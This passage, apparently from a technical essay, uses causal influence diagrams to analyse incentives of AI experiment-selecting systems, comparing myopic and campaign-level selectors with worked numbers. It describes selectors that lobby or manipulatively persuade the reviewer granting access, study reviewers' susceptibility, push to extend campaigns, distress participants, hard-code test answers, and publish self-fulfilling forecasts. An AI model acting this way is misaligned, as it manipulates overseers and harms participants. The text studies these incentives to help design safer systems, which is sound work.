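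Carey deals with this by defining four versions of each incentive. They differ in whether the incentive must be present under all policies or only some, and in whether we consider every possible policy or only the optimal ones. To test for an incentive, we pick one decision, treat every other decision as a structure node, and apply the ordinary graph test. Carey proves that if the diagram fails the test, that decision has none of the four versions of the incentive. This holds for response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives.

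This partly addresses control and response incentives, which van Merwijk and colleagues left to future work in 2022. The extension is strongest for ruling incentives out, because Carey does not prove that every diagram that passes has a model in which the incentive remains when all decisions are optimal.

### A separate utility for each step

A natural diagram for a one-step selector gives each decision its own utility node, as if a new agent took over for every experiment. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of diagram for a training method that optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness. The paper applies the single-decision test to one action at a time. An action has control incentives on the current state and its own two rewards, but none on later states or rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning,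 it also has control incentives on all later states and rewards. In the corresponding diagram for a selector, the only utility node for the decision at step t is the gain at step t.

Even when decisions are split between agents, an early agent can still have an incentive to influence later decisions if it counts later utility. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw a system whose reward function may change, with a separate agent for each step. The first agent evaluates all future states by the first reward function. Unless it is designed to ignore changes to that function, it may have reason to preserve it and so influence the second agent's action.

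The result can also depend on where we draw the boundary of the agent. Carey discusses Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the agent as maximising reward, the next state has an instrumental control incentive, but if we draw it as maximising the estimate, its effect on the next state is only a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and a harmful influence on the state could be just as finely tuned to the reward in either case. Similarly, if a selector's gain node uses a prediction that the selector learned to make from whole campaigns, the selector would behave like a campaign-level one even though the diagram shows a one-step selector.

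### Value of information over several decisions

A complete test for value of information can handle several decisions directly, but it requires the diagram to be soluble (also called having sufficient recall). In a soluble diagram we can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the earlier decisions followed.

To check this, van Merwijk and colleagues add to each decision a new parent that represents its decision rule. It must then be possible to order the decisions so that each decision, together with its observations, d-separates the rules of all earlier decisions from the utilities downstream of it. A system that remembers all its past decisions and observations always meets this condition, as do some systems that forget part of their history.

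Whether an experiment selector qualifies depends on its memory. One that can consult every earlier design and record, along with whatever else it saw at the time, is soluble. Now suppose that it keeps only its current belief and can see the state of the equipment, budget and permissions. The following route is then open:

rule for design 1 → design 1 → belief 1 ← record 1 ← outcome 1 ← target → outcome 2 → record 2 → belief 2 → gain 2.

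The route is open because Belief 1, a collider, is known and nothing else on the route is. The diagram is therefore not soluble. In practice, the forgotten design would add nothing, because an exact Bayesian belief already contains everything the earlier data reveal about the target. But this depends on the functions in the model, which the graph does not show. Adding information links from the earlier design, record and observations makes the diagram soluble.

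Once a diagram is soluble, we delete information links from nonrequisite observations one at a time until no such links are left. We repeat the process because one deletion can make another possible. Suppose the selector names a sample file after seeing the sample's colour, and the next design decision sees both the name and the colour. The name gives that decision no useful information beyond the colour, so we delete the link from the name. The naming decision then has no directed path to a gain node, so we can also delete the link from the colour to the naming decision.

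Earlier work showed that this test is sound for diagrams with several decisions, and van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it is complete. They also added the test to PyCID, an open-source program for analysing influence diagrams.

The proof covers observations of structure nodes but not memories of past decisions. Suppose that utility depends on two decisions, and the first is known when the second is made. The first decision passes the graph test as an observation, but remembering it has no value because the best policy can fix both choices in advance.

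A system that forgets some of what it has observed can benefit from remembering its past decisions. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which a system sees a coin toss before its first decision but has forgotten the result by its second, which must match the coin. If the system remembers its first decision, it can use that decision to record the result and always match the coin. Otherwise it succeeds half the time. An experiment selector could similarly use its choice of design to pass on data it is not supposed to keep. For diagrams without sufficient recall, the paper proves that one condition of an existing test is necessary, but leaves open whether the whole test is complete.

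These graph tests show whether information can have value, but calculating how much is harder. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that deciding whether perfect information is worth at least a given amount is NP-complete, even for a decision-maker that forgets nothing. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. The calculation becomes manageable if the number of situations the decision-maker could confuse with one another is limited.

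### The reviewer example as a diagram

In the reviewer example, the choice that the laboratory's rule makes in slot 2 becomes a structure node, "test run in slot 2". The full diagram has these nodes and arrows:

| Node | Type | Arrows from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Structure | None | Yes or no, at even odds |
| Choice in slot 1 | Decision | None | TEST, CALIBRATE or LOBBY |
| Outcome 1 | Structure | Answer, choice | Result of the rough test after TEST, otherwise none |
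| Record 1 | Structure | Outcome 1 | Copy of outcome 1 |
| Belief 1 | Structure | Record 1 | Probability of "yes" after slot 1 |
| Gain 1 | Utility | Belief 1 | 1 bit minus the entropy of belief 1 |
| Rough-test error | Structure | Choice | 0.1 after CALIBRATE, otherwise 0.3 |
| Reviewer's view | Structure | Choice | Favourable with probability 0.9 after LOBBY, otherwise 0.4 |
| Approval | Structure | Reviewer's view | Yes if the view is favourable |
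| Test run in slot 2 | Structure | Approval | Precise test if approved, otherwise rough test |
| Outcome 2 | Structure | Answer, test run, rough-test error | Result of the test in slot 2 |
| Record 2 | Structure | Outcome 2 | Copy of outcome 2 |
| Belief 2 | Structure | Belief 1, record 2, test run, rough-test error | Probability of "yes" after slot 2 |
| Gain 2 | Utility | Belief 1, belief 2 | Entropy of belief 1 minus entropy of belief 2 |

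The campaign-level selector has both gain nodes as utilities. For the one-step selector, we delete gain 2 and keep everything else, because the laboratory works the same way with either selector.

The example's assumptions rule out several arrows. No arrow runs from the answer or record 1 to the reviewer, so early results cannot affect approval. No arrow runs directly from the choice to either record, so the selector cannot edit the log. The test run in slot 2 depends only on approval because the precise test, with an error of 0.05, is always better than the rough one. If calibration could bring the rough test's error below 0.05, the diagram would also need an arrow from that error to the test run in slot 2.

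## Testing a campaign-level selector: incentives that future experiments create

The diagram of a campaign-level selector has one gain node per experiment. Each extra gain node can create instrumental control incentives on variables that previously had no path to a utility node, even though nothing in the laboratory has changed.

### Paths to the later gain nodes

In the reviewer diagram, if gain 1 is the only utility node, a single directed path leads from the choice in slot 1 to utility:

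choice → outcome 1 → record 1 → belief 1 → gain 1.

Adding gain 2 brings in the equipment:

choice → rough-test error → outcome 2 → record 2 → belief 2 → gain 2.

It also brings in the reviewer's permission and the access that depends on it:

choice → reviewer's view → approval → test run in slot 2 → outcome 2 → record 2 → belief 2 → gain 2.

The data from slot 1 now also have a second path, because belief 2 starts from belief 1. The diagram now admits an instrumental control incentive on every variable between the choice and gain 2. It still admits none on the answer to the laboratory's question, because no arrow leads into that node.

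The example has no nodes for the budget or for the continuation of the campaign, because every action uses exactly one slot and slot 2 always takes place. In a laboratory where the first experiment can be cheap or expensive, the diagram needs the path

choice → money left → outcome 2 → record 2 → belief 2 → gain 2.

If a manager looks at the first results and decides whether to go on, it needs

choice → outcome 1 → record 1 → manager's decision → outcome 2 → record 2 → belief 2 → gain 2.

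The selector may then have reason to pick a first experiment whose results will impress the manager, even if another experiment would teach more.

In a longer campaign, every gain node is downstream of the first decision, but only the final gain node is downstream of the last decision. Given the same history, a campaign-level selector and a one-step selector therefore choose the same final experiment. The incentives described above affect the earlier decisions, which people may have least reason to watch because little has happened yet.

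### Solving the reviewer example

The graph test shows which incentives are possible. To find out what the selector does, we add up the expected information from both slots, in bits:

| Choice in slot 1 | Gain in slot 1 | Gain in slot 2 if approved | Gain in slot 2 if refused | Chance of approval | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.119 | 0.618 | 0.100 | 0.4 | 0.426 |
| CALIBRATE | 0 | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.4 | 0.604 |
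| LOBBY | 0 | 0.714 | 0.119 | 0.9 | 0.654 |

For LOBBY, the total is 0.9 × 0.714 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.654. The calculation for CALIBRATE has the same form. The calculation for TEST is longer because the second result partly repeats the first. If the reviewer approves, the rough and precise tests agree 68% of the time, so the pair of results has an entropy of 1.904 bits. Test errors account for 0.881 + 0.286 bits of that, so the two tests together provide 0.737 bits about the answer. The first test provides 0.119 of those bits, which leaves 0.618 for the second.

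The campaign-level selector therefore lobbies, whereas a one-step selector would run the test. Lobbying beats calibration by 0.050 bits, so moderate changes to the numbers can reverse the choice. For example, the selector would calibrate if lobbying raised the chance of approval to less than about 0.816, instead of to 0.9.

The choice also depends on whether the selector expects the campaign to continue. Suppose slot 2 might not take place, for reasons the selector cannot influence. Lobbying is still the best choice if the chance of slot 2 is above about 34%. Below that, it is better to run the test and gain its 0.119 bits immediately.

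It might seem that a longer campaign would always strengthen the case for lobbying, since permission could then be used many times. Suppose that the reviewer's decision applies to all later slots, and that the laboratory runs its best permitted test in each of them, with independent errors. The totals are then:

| Slots after slot 1 | CALIBRATE | LOBBY |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 | 0.654 |
| 2 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
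| 3 | 0.900 | 0.892 |

With three later slots, calibrating the rough test is better than lobbying. Three runs of the calibrated test resolve most of the uncertainty, so a refusal makes little difference. A selector that lobbied and failed can only repeat the uncalibrated test. Extending a campaign never removes a path from the diagram, but it can change which path the best policy uses.

### Applying the formal definition

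The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares the optimal policy's average utility with its average utility when one variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision.

The optimal policy here is to lobby. To test approval, we let it behave as it would have after CALIBRATE, when the reviewer approves with probability 0.4. The selector still spends slot 1 on lobbying and still has an uncalibrated rough test. Its expected total is

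0.4 × 0.714 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.357 bits.

The actual total is 0.654, so the effect on approval adds 0.297 bits. Lobbying is the only optimal choice, and the two averages differ, so approval has an instrumental control incentive. Without its effect on the reviewer's decision, lobbying would be the worst of the three options, so a designer could remove its advantage by holding approval fixed in the objective.

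The accuracy of the instrument passes the same test. This time we let the rough-test error behave as it would have after CALIBRATE and keep everything else as it is after LOBBY. The expected total is

0.9 × 0.714 + 0.1 × 0.531 = 0.695 bits.

This differs from 0.654, so the rough-test error also has an instrumental control incentive. The selector does not calibrate, but the definition requires only that the decision could change utility through that variable.

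The similarity is even closer if lobbying is impossible. The selector then calibrates, for an expected 0.604 bits. Holding the rough-test error at 0.3 reduces this to 0.357, so the effect on the instrument is worth 0.247 bits. A laboratory would usually welcome calibration and object to a system that lobbies its reviewers, but both effects satisfy the same definition and are similar in size.

Extra gain nodes thus allow both useful preparation and unwelcome influence. Somebody has to decide which variables the selector may affect, using knowledge that the diagram doesn't contain. A rule that lets the selector affect equipment but not people would not be enough. It would forbid legitimate influence, such as sending a reviewer an accurate description of a proposed test, and it would allow unacceptable uses of equipment, such as calibrating an instrument with another team's last reference sample.

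### Responding to the reviewer

The later gain node also gives the selector a reason to adapt to the reviewer who controls access. Suppose some reviewers cannot be persuaded and approve with probability 0.4 whatever the selector does. We add a node for the reviewer's openness to persuasion, with an arrow to the reviewer's view and an information link to the choice in slot 1.

Openness is a requisite observation, because this route to a utility node is open:

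openness → reviewer's view → approval → test run in slot 2 → outcome 2 → record 2 → belief 2 → gain 2.

The link from openness to the choice therefore stays in the minimal reduction, and the diagram admits a response incentive on openness. When the reviewer can be persuaded, the selector lobbies, which yields 0.654 bits. When the reviewer cannot, lobbying yields only 0.357 bits, so the selector calibrates instead and gets 0.604. Each choice is uniquely optimal, so every optimal policy's decision depends on whether the reviewer can be persuaded, which confirms the incentive. Without gain 2, openness would be nonrequisite and the incentive could not arise.

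Knowing the type of reviewer can also be valuable. If half of all reviewers are open to persuasion and the selector cannot tell which, lobbying leads to approval 65% of the time and is worth 0.505 bits. Calibrating is worth 0.604 bits, so the selector does better to calibrate every time. If it can tell which reviewers are open, it lobbies only those and averages 0.629 bits. A reviewer's openness is unrelated to the laboratory's question, so learning it has an expected information gain of zero, but its value of information is 0.025 bits. A campaign-level selector may therefore have reason to examine a reviewer's past decisions even though its objective refers only to the target.

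### Total information gain

Scoring only the final state of knowledge would not remove these incentives, since a policy's expected score is the same whether its reward comes in steps or at the end. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, prove this as a theorem. For a policy π that chooses n experiments, the total expected information gain is

Iₙ(π) = E[EIG(d₁) + EIG(d₂ | h₁) + … + EIG(dₙ | hₙ₋₁)] = E[log p(hₙ | θ, π) − log p(hₙ | π)].

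Here p(hₙ | θ, π) is the probability of the complete history if the target's value is θ, and p(hₙ | π) is that probability averaged over all the target's possible values. The score is high when the history would have been much less likely under other values.

The proof begins by writing each expected information gain as an average fall in entropy, from H(θ | hₜ₋₁) to H(θ | hₜ). When we add these up, the entropy after experiment 1 appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, as does every other intermediate entropy. They all cancel, which leaves

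Iₙ(π) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | hₙ)].

Bayes' rule turns this difference into the logarithms above. In the reviewer example, the two gains add up to 1 bit minus the entropy of belief 2. The selector would still lobby if we replaced both gain nodes with a single node at the end of the campaign.

*Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Shen and Huan, 2021) proves the same equivalence for a slightly different score, which measures how far each result moves the belief. Shen and Huan point out that a greedy selector makes sense only with a reward after each experiment, because otherwise it has nothing to maximise until the last one. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* extends the equivalence to campaigns whose length depends on the results. Whether a selector is one-step therefore depends on whether it counts later rewards in each decision, not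 on whether the reward is split into steps.

The theorem also has a practical use. Because the score depends on the complete history, a system can learn to choose experiments without calculating its belief after each one. Deep Adaptive Design, the method that Foster and colleagues introduce, trains a neural network in simulation:

1. Draw a value of the target from the starting probabilities.
2. Let the network choose each design in turn, and simulate each outcome.
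3. Draw many other possible values of the target, and calculate how likely the complete history would have been under each of them.
4. Adjust the network so that the history favours the true value more strongly over the others.

The score in the third step is on average no higher than the true information gain, and it approaches the true gain as the number of alternative values grows. After training, the network receives the history so far and returns the next design almost immediately. The network is a campaign-level selector because training rewards the first choice for its effect on the whole history.

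In this method's original form, however, experiments can affect one another only through data. Foster and colleagues assume that the outcomes are independent once the target and the designs are known, so an experiment cannot wear out an instrument, use up a sample or affect whether someone approves the next request. The diagram for such a system has no paths through equipment or permissions, and the system plans ahead only in choosing which questions to ask.

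### What lookahead changes in published problems

Planning for later experiments, or lookahead, can change the first choice even when data are the only link between experiments. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with the task of cutting a line into three pieces as equal as possible. A greedy method makes its first cut in the middle and then has to cut one of the halves. A method that plans both cuts places them at one third and two thirds.

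The same pattern appeared in a network trained to find a signal source on a line using two measurements. The source was most likely to be near zero, and the best single measurement was exactly at zero. The greedy policy measured there first and was then equally likely to search left or right. The network first measured at about −0.4, then searched to the right of that point, and gained more information in total. The greedy policy in this comparison was exact, so calculation errors cannot explain the difference.

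Larger comparisons are harder to interpret. With 30 measurements and two sources on a plane, the trained network's total information was between 10.9 and 12.4 on the paper's scale, compared with 8.8 to 9.1 for a greedy method. Errors in the greedy method's approximations may account for some of that gap. In a third problem, which used four observations to estimate an infection rate, the network scored 2.113 and the greedy method 2.076. The standard error of the greedy score was 0.034, so this result does not establish that the network is better.

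A moving sensor adds a physical link between experiments, because each move determines where the next one starts. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) simulates a vehicle that takes two readings along a line to locate a source of contaminant. The source is probably near position 0. The vehicle starts at 5.5 and can move up to 3 units before each reading. The air is calm until the first reading, and then wind carries the plume 10 units to the right before the second.

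The greedy policy usually moved left, towards the plume, and then had to follow it back to the right. The campaign-level policy usually moved right straight away, which gave a poor first reading but put the vehicle in a good position for the second. The campaign-level policy scored higher, but the score subtracts a penalty for movement, and Huan and Marzouk attribute the greedy policy's lower score to the penalty for chasing the plume. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much more information the campaign-level policy gathered.

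In another of their simulations, the vehicle also carries a precise sensor, with a noise variance of 0.25 instead of 4. It may use this sensor only after the variance of the belief about the source's position, which starts at 4, has fallen below 3. The wind, starting point and costs are the same as before. The campaign-level policy now moves left first, reversing its earlier choice, because a good first reading can make the precise sensor available. It met the condition in about 55% of runs, compared with 8% for a plan fixed in advance. Qualifying runs had an average score of 0.51, and the others −0.01.

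This is close to the reviewer example, since the selector gives up a better position to gain access to a better instrument. But the vehicle can gain access only by narrowing down the source's position, which is what the rule is supposed to encourage, while a reviewer can change their mind without anyone learning anything about the target. Huan and Marzouk do not report how a greedy policy performs under the rule. Such a policy might often qualify by accident, because it tended to move left anyway.

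Shen and Huan give the clearest case of a first step that only prepares for the second. Their sensor starts in the centre of a square and takes two readings, at times 0.15 and 0.32. The source releases nothing until time 0.16, so the first reading cannot show where the source is. The second reading is most informative at the corners, but the sensor cannot reach a corner in one move.

The greedy policy stays in the centre for the first reading, because moving incurs a penalty and brings no immediate information. The campaign-level policy moves towards a corner despite the penalty and gets much closer to it by the second reading. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the penalty for the early move was 0.040, and the final totals were 2.941 for the campaign-level policy and 2.022 for the greedy one. The average advantage was much smaller. The campaign-level policy also had more low-scoring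 runs, mainly when the source was far from the corner it had chosen.

Shen and Huan then added wind that strengthens over time and removed the penalty for movement. A single early reading was most informative towards the lower left, but the upper right became more informative later. The greedy policy went to the lower left first, and the campaign-level policy went to the upper right.

| Simulation | Greedy policy | Plan fixed in advance | Campaign-level policy | Costs in the score |
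|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, wind starts after first reading | 0.07 | Not reported | 0.15 | Operation and movement |
| Line, precise sensor behind a rule | Not reported | 0.15 | 0.26 | Operation and movement |
| Square, source inactive at first reading | 0.552 | Not reported | 0.615 | Movement |
| Square, strengthening wind | 1.178 | 1.264 | 1.344 | None |

These averages are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The last row is the best measure of what lookahead adds, because its score counts only information. The campaign-level policy gained 14% more information than the greedy policy, a difference of about 0.24 bits. Shen and Huan trained both policies with the same method and changed only which rewards counted, so the comparison does not favour one approximation method over another.

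In that simulation, even the plan fixed in advance, which could not respond to the first reading, did better than the greedy policy, so foresight was worth more than feedback. In a third simulation by Shen and Huan, the plume example with four readings described earlier, the greedy policy outscored the fixed plan. The campaign-level policy, which has both foresight and feedback, came first each time. In the plume example, its first reading typically narrowed the source's possible positions to a half circle, while the greedy policy's left a full circle and so gave less guidance on where to go next.

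### Continuation and later methods

All of these simulations fix the number of experiments. When the number can vary, we can calculate the value of continuing the campaign. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* includes a simple problem with an exact solution, in which one, two, three and four experiments provide 2.203, 2.547, 2.749 and 2.892 nats. Each experiment adds information, but less than the one before. With no penalty for each experiment, the best policy always continues to the maximum number. With a penalty of 0.25 per experiment, it stops after two, and with a penalty of 0.5, it stops after one.

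An objective that counts only information therefore gives a selector no reason to stop early. If its choices can affect whether people extend or cancel the campaign, continuation becomes a mediator. By the figures above, a fourth experiment would add 0.143 nats, so a selector could gain up to that much by securing one. Penalizing each experiment can make stopping optimal, but a selector may still have reason to influence continuation while the next experiment adds more to the objective than the penalty subtracts.

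A system may fail to act on this value if it never discovers it. The paper also trains policies for a moving sensor that can take up to four readings, with a penalty of 0.5 for each. With ordinary training, the policy stopped after about 2.4 readings on average, because early mistakes made later readings look worthless and the policy then rarely tried them. Forcing longer campaigns at the start of training produced a final policy that took slightly more than three readings on average and scored substantially higher. The first policy had therefore stopped early because it had not found the best strategy.

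Other recent methods differ in which links between experiments they allow. Aretz, Lynn and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Experimental Design of a Moving Sensor for Linear Bayesian Inverse Problems*, plan a sensor's whole path before it sets off. In their linear model, the final uncertainty depends on the path but not on the readings, so adapting the path to the readings could not reduce it further. The path has to avoid obstacles, which the model treats as fixed. No arrow runs from the path to the obstacles, so the selector has no instrumental control incentive on them. The same would be true of a permission that the selector could not change.

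*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) applies Deep Adaptive Design to finding which of many factors affect a process. Twelve factors with two settings each have 4,096 combinations, far too many to test one by one. The paper's network learns from the information that a whole campaign provides about which factors matter. In simulations, it matched or outperformed the strongest non-adaptive method, with the largest gains when experiments were scarce relative to the number of factors. The comparison does not separate the benefit of lookahead from that of feedback. The model also still assumes that experiments affect one another only through data.

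*MD-BED* drops that assumption. In its model, an outcome can depend on everything the same designer has done before, so an early experiment can alter the system that later experiments measure. This allows the paths through equipment that the original Deep Adaptive Design excluded. The paper studies several designers, such as separate laboratories, that choose experiments independently but pool their data. Training the designers together on the pooled information produced more information than training each one alone, because designers trained alone often duplicated what others had collected. The model still assumes that one designer's experiments do not affect another's outcomes. A diagram of laboratories that share an instrument, a budget or a reviewer would need arrows for those effects, and each designer could then have an incentive to influence what the others can measure.

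## Testing a one-step selector: incentives that remain

To test a one-step selector, we delete gain 2 from the reviewer diagram and leave the laboratory unchanged. TEST is now worth 0.119 bits, and CALIBRATE and LOBBY are worth nothing because they produce no data in slot 1, so the selector runs TEST.

### What drops out

The only path left from the choice to utility runs through the result of the first test. The choice can still change the reviewer's view, the approval and the accuracy of the rough test in slot 2, but none of these leads to a utility node any more. The graph test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on any of them, whatever numbers we put in the table. The formal definition gives the same result. If the selector runs the test but approval behaves as it would have after LOBBY, the score is still 0.119 bits.

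For the same reason, a one-step selector has no incentive to enlarge its next budget. The first experiment may change how much money is left, but the path from the remaining money ends at belief 2. The selector can still have a response incentive on its current budget. If that budget limits which experiments can run today, it affects outcome 1, and a selector that observes it has reason to choose an experiment it can afford.

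The reviewer's openness to persuasion is now a nonrequisite observation. With the choice known, every remaining path from openness to gain 1 goes through slot 2 and then through either outcome 2 (towards the answer) or belief 2 (towards belief 1). Both are colliders on these paths, and neither they nor their descendants are known, so the paths are blocked. The minimal reduction therefore deletes the link from openness to the choice, and the selector has no reason to study the reviewer's past decisions.

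The selector can still affect the reviewer by accident. If the rough test were loud enough to annoy the reviewer, the selector would run it anyway, because annoying the reviewer does not change its score. The selector might also lobby when actions tie. If the rough test were out of order, all three actions would score zero and every policy would be optimal, so whether the selector lobbied would depend on how its program breaks ties. A designer would want a rule that settles ties in favour of doing nothing.

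### Incentives inside the step

Deleting the later gain nodes does nothing to the path that leads to the current one. Suppose the rough test is a perception experiment with human participants, and a harsher stimulus, such as a louder noise, puts them on edge and cuts the error from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected gain rises from 0.119 to 0.531 bits by way of

design → participants' condition → outcome 1 → record 1 → belief 1 → gain 1.

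To apply the definition, we assume that the laboratory measures the participants' stress and calculates the error rate from it. This adds an arrow from their condition to belief 1. If we keep the harsh stimulus but set the participants' condition to what it would have been under the mild one, the gain falls back to 0.119 bits. The effect on the participants therefore accounts for the harsh stimulus's entire advantage of 0.412 bits.

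If the selector instead assumed an error of 0.1 whenever the stimulus was harsh, gain 1 would be 0.531 bits even if the noise had affected nobody. The diagram would still admit the incentive, but this model would not have it.

An information objective has no term for distress, and researchers who design dose-finding trials have had to add one. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) describes 2003 work by Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger, who chose doses for the information they would give but added a constraint to avoid highly toxic ones. *An information-theoretic Phase I/II design for molecularly targeted agents* (2018) uses a safety constraint that becomes stricter as the trial progresses, so that early uncertainty does not rule out a treatment that may turn out to be safe.

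A penalty is the softer option. *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) presents a method that divides the information from a design by a penalty for toxicity and lack of efficacy. The toxicity part is

(1 − probability of toxicity)^(−C),

where C sets how much toxicity counts. We can borrow this form for the perception experiment. If the harsh stimulus distresses half the participants and the mild one distresses nobody, the penalties are 2^C and 1. With C = 2, the harsh stimulus scores 0.531 / 4 = 0.133 and still beats 0.119. With C = 3 it scores 0.066 and loses. A penalty therefore protects participants only if somebody has set it high enough, whereas a constraint excludes the harsh stimulus however informative it is.

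The reviewer can also end up back inside the step. Suppose approval comes just before each experiment runs, and the design includes the wording of the request. The diagram then contains

design → reviewer's view → approval → outcome 1 → record 1 → belief 1 → gain 1.

Suppose a plain request succeeds 40% of the time and a manipulative one 90%, and the laboratory falls back on the rough test after a refusal. The plain request is then worth 0.357 bits and the manipulative one 0.654 bits, so a one-step selector picks the manipulative one. The reviewer in the original example was protected only because the approval came too late to count.

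Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their training method, which still gives the system an incentive to make its overseer think well of the current action. They also describe a cheat that needs only one step, in which a system that writes code to pass known tests hard-codes the expected answers. Falsifying records, covered in its own section, can also benefit the system within one experiment.

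### Targets that the experiment can change

When an experiment can alter its own target, the result depends on the score's starting point. Suppose the target is whether a sample will be solid or liquid at the next reading, and both are equally likely. The selector can run the rough test or freeze the sample, which makes "solid" certain.

One way to score the experiment is to start from the uncertainty before the selector chose a design, as in the persuasive questionnaire example. Freezing the sample then scores the full 1 bit. The other way is to use mutual information given the design, which starts from the uncertainty that remains once the design is known. Anyone who knows that the sample will be frozen already knows that it will be solid, so freezing it scores zero.

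Mutual information also has a weakness when the selector can already predict the result fairly well. If the sample will be solid with probability 0.9, warming it to its melting point makes solid and liquid equally likely, so the test yields more information.

| Chance of "solid" beforehand | Action | Score from uncertainty before the design | Mutual information given the design |
|---|---|---|---|
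| 0.5 | Test | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | Freeze | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Test | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | Freeze | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Warm, then test | −0.412 | 0.119 |

The first score rewards making the world predictable, while the second can reward making it unpredictable and then observing it. The path design → later state → outcome → record → belief → gain is open for both scores, so the graph test does not distinguish these incentives. Scoring knowledge of the sample's state before the experiment avoids both problems, but does not help a laboratory that needs to know the later state.

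Simulated agents have shown something like both tendencies. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed an agent with a narrow field of view in a two-room environment where particles moved around one room. The agent could stop any particle within view. When it was rewarded for information gain, measured against what its model predicted after its own action, it found the particles and watched them but did not stop them. When it was rewarded for keeping the world in as few different states as possible, it found and stopped them.

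In another environment, an agent rewarded for both stability and information gain tended to trap a moving box instead of freezing it, leaving it to bounce between the agent and a wall. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that some movement was worth keeping because it supplied more information. They also warn that an agent rewarded for stability might learn to trap or destroy living things. These agents learned from rewards over many steps, so the experiments show the effect of the reward, not of a short horizon.

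In forecasting, a case with no horizon, the only action is to publish a probability. Standard theory uses strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by reporting their real belief. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most of this work assumes the forecast cannot affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

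Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate, because each produces exactly the chance that it states. If the forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then by our calculation the best forecast is about 97%, which makes the real chance of a run about 94%. It scores −0.364 bits on average, compared with −0.469 for an accurate forecast of 10%. The forecaster therefore scores best by publishing a forecast that makes a run very likely and slightly overstates its chance.

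Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the logarithmic one, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast does not score best. For yes/no questions, if the forecast's influence is bounded, they can design rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that does deter it in his model of yes/no forecasts. An experiment selector that publishes its probabilities while people can still act on them is in the same position as the newspaper's AI.

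### How much fits into one step

The definition of a one-step selector does not fix the length of a step, which so far has been one slot. Suppose the laboratory calls the whole campaign, both slots together, "one experiment", so that a single gain node scores the result of both. TEST, CALIBRATE and LOBBY are then worth 0.426, 0.604 and 0.654 bits, the same as for the campaign-level selector. The selector therefore lobbies, even though it still counts only the experiment it is choosing.

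Farquhar and colleagues say a step ends when the system receives a reward, or a response from the environment that it could take into account in its next action. They advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately and, by a safe margin, too small for the system to do unacceptable harm within it. They add that this could be a strong constraint for very capable systems, and that nobody knows how short the steps would have to be.

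Researchers may want longer steps for ordinary scientific reasons. The selector in *Active Inference with People* chooses one trivia question for one participant, updates its estimates after the answer, and can stop when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information. The paper warns that this rule can stop too early, because a short series of questions may be informative even if the next one alone is not. Choosing questions in groups would be a natural remedy, but any effect of one question on the next in its group would then occur within a single step.

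### A greedy selector from 2026

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that runs psychology experiments on people recruited online. In one set of experiments, participants saw pairs of coin-flip sequences and picked the sequence in each pair that looked more random. The system keeps a registry of competing theories, written as programs that predict people's answers. It builds each experiment greedily, repeatedly adding the stimulus that most increases the information the whole set is expected to give about which theory is right. After the experiment, AI agents criticise the best theory and write new ones, a pruning rule removes theories that fit poorly, and the cycle repeats.

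The objective counts only the experiment under design, so this is a one-step selector, but its steps are large. In one coin-flip experiment, 40 participants each answered questions about 64 pairs, which produced 2,560 answers before the selector chose again. That step included the stimuli and their order, the participants' attention and fatigue during a session of about five and a half minutes, any effect of earlier pairs on later answers, the answers, and the record of them.

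The selector controls few of these directly because it only chooses among sets of stimuli. A template fixes the instructions, the layout and the response buttons, and the selector cannot request more money or more participants. It gained one unintended influence because a template error ordered the coin-flip pairs by expected information instead of randomly. Its ranking therefore also determined which pairs participants saw while they were fresh.

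To run the graph test, we need to know what the gain node depends on. Auto-Psych calculates expected information from the theories' simulated answers, before anybody takes part:

stimuli → predicted answers → predicted gain.

The participants' real fatigue and answers are not on this path, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on them, and any fatigue that a set of stimuli causes is a side effect.

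This reassurance depends on the theories leaving out fatigue. In the coin-flip experiments, they predict answers from the two sequences, in some cases with parameters for differences between people, but none takes a participant's tiredness as an input. If a theory did predict fatigue, the selector could choose stimuli for their predicted effect on it, even though real fatigue would still not be on the path. Training a selector on the information from completed experiments would make real fatigue a mediator.

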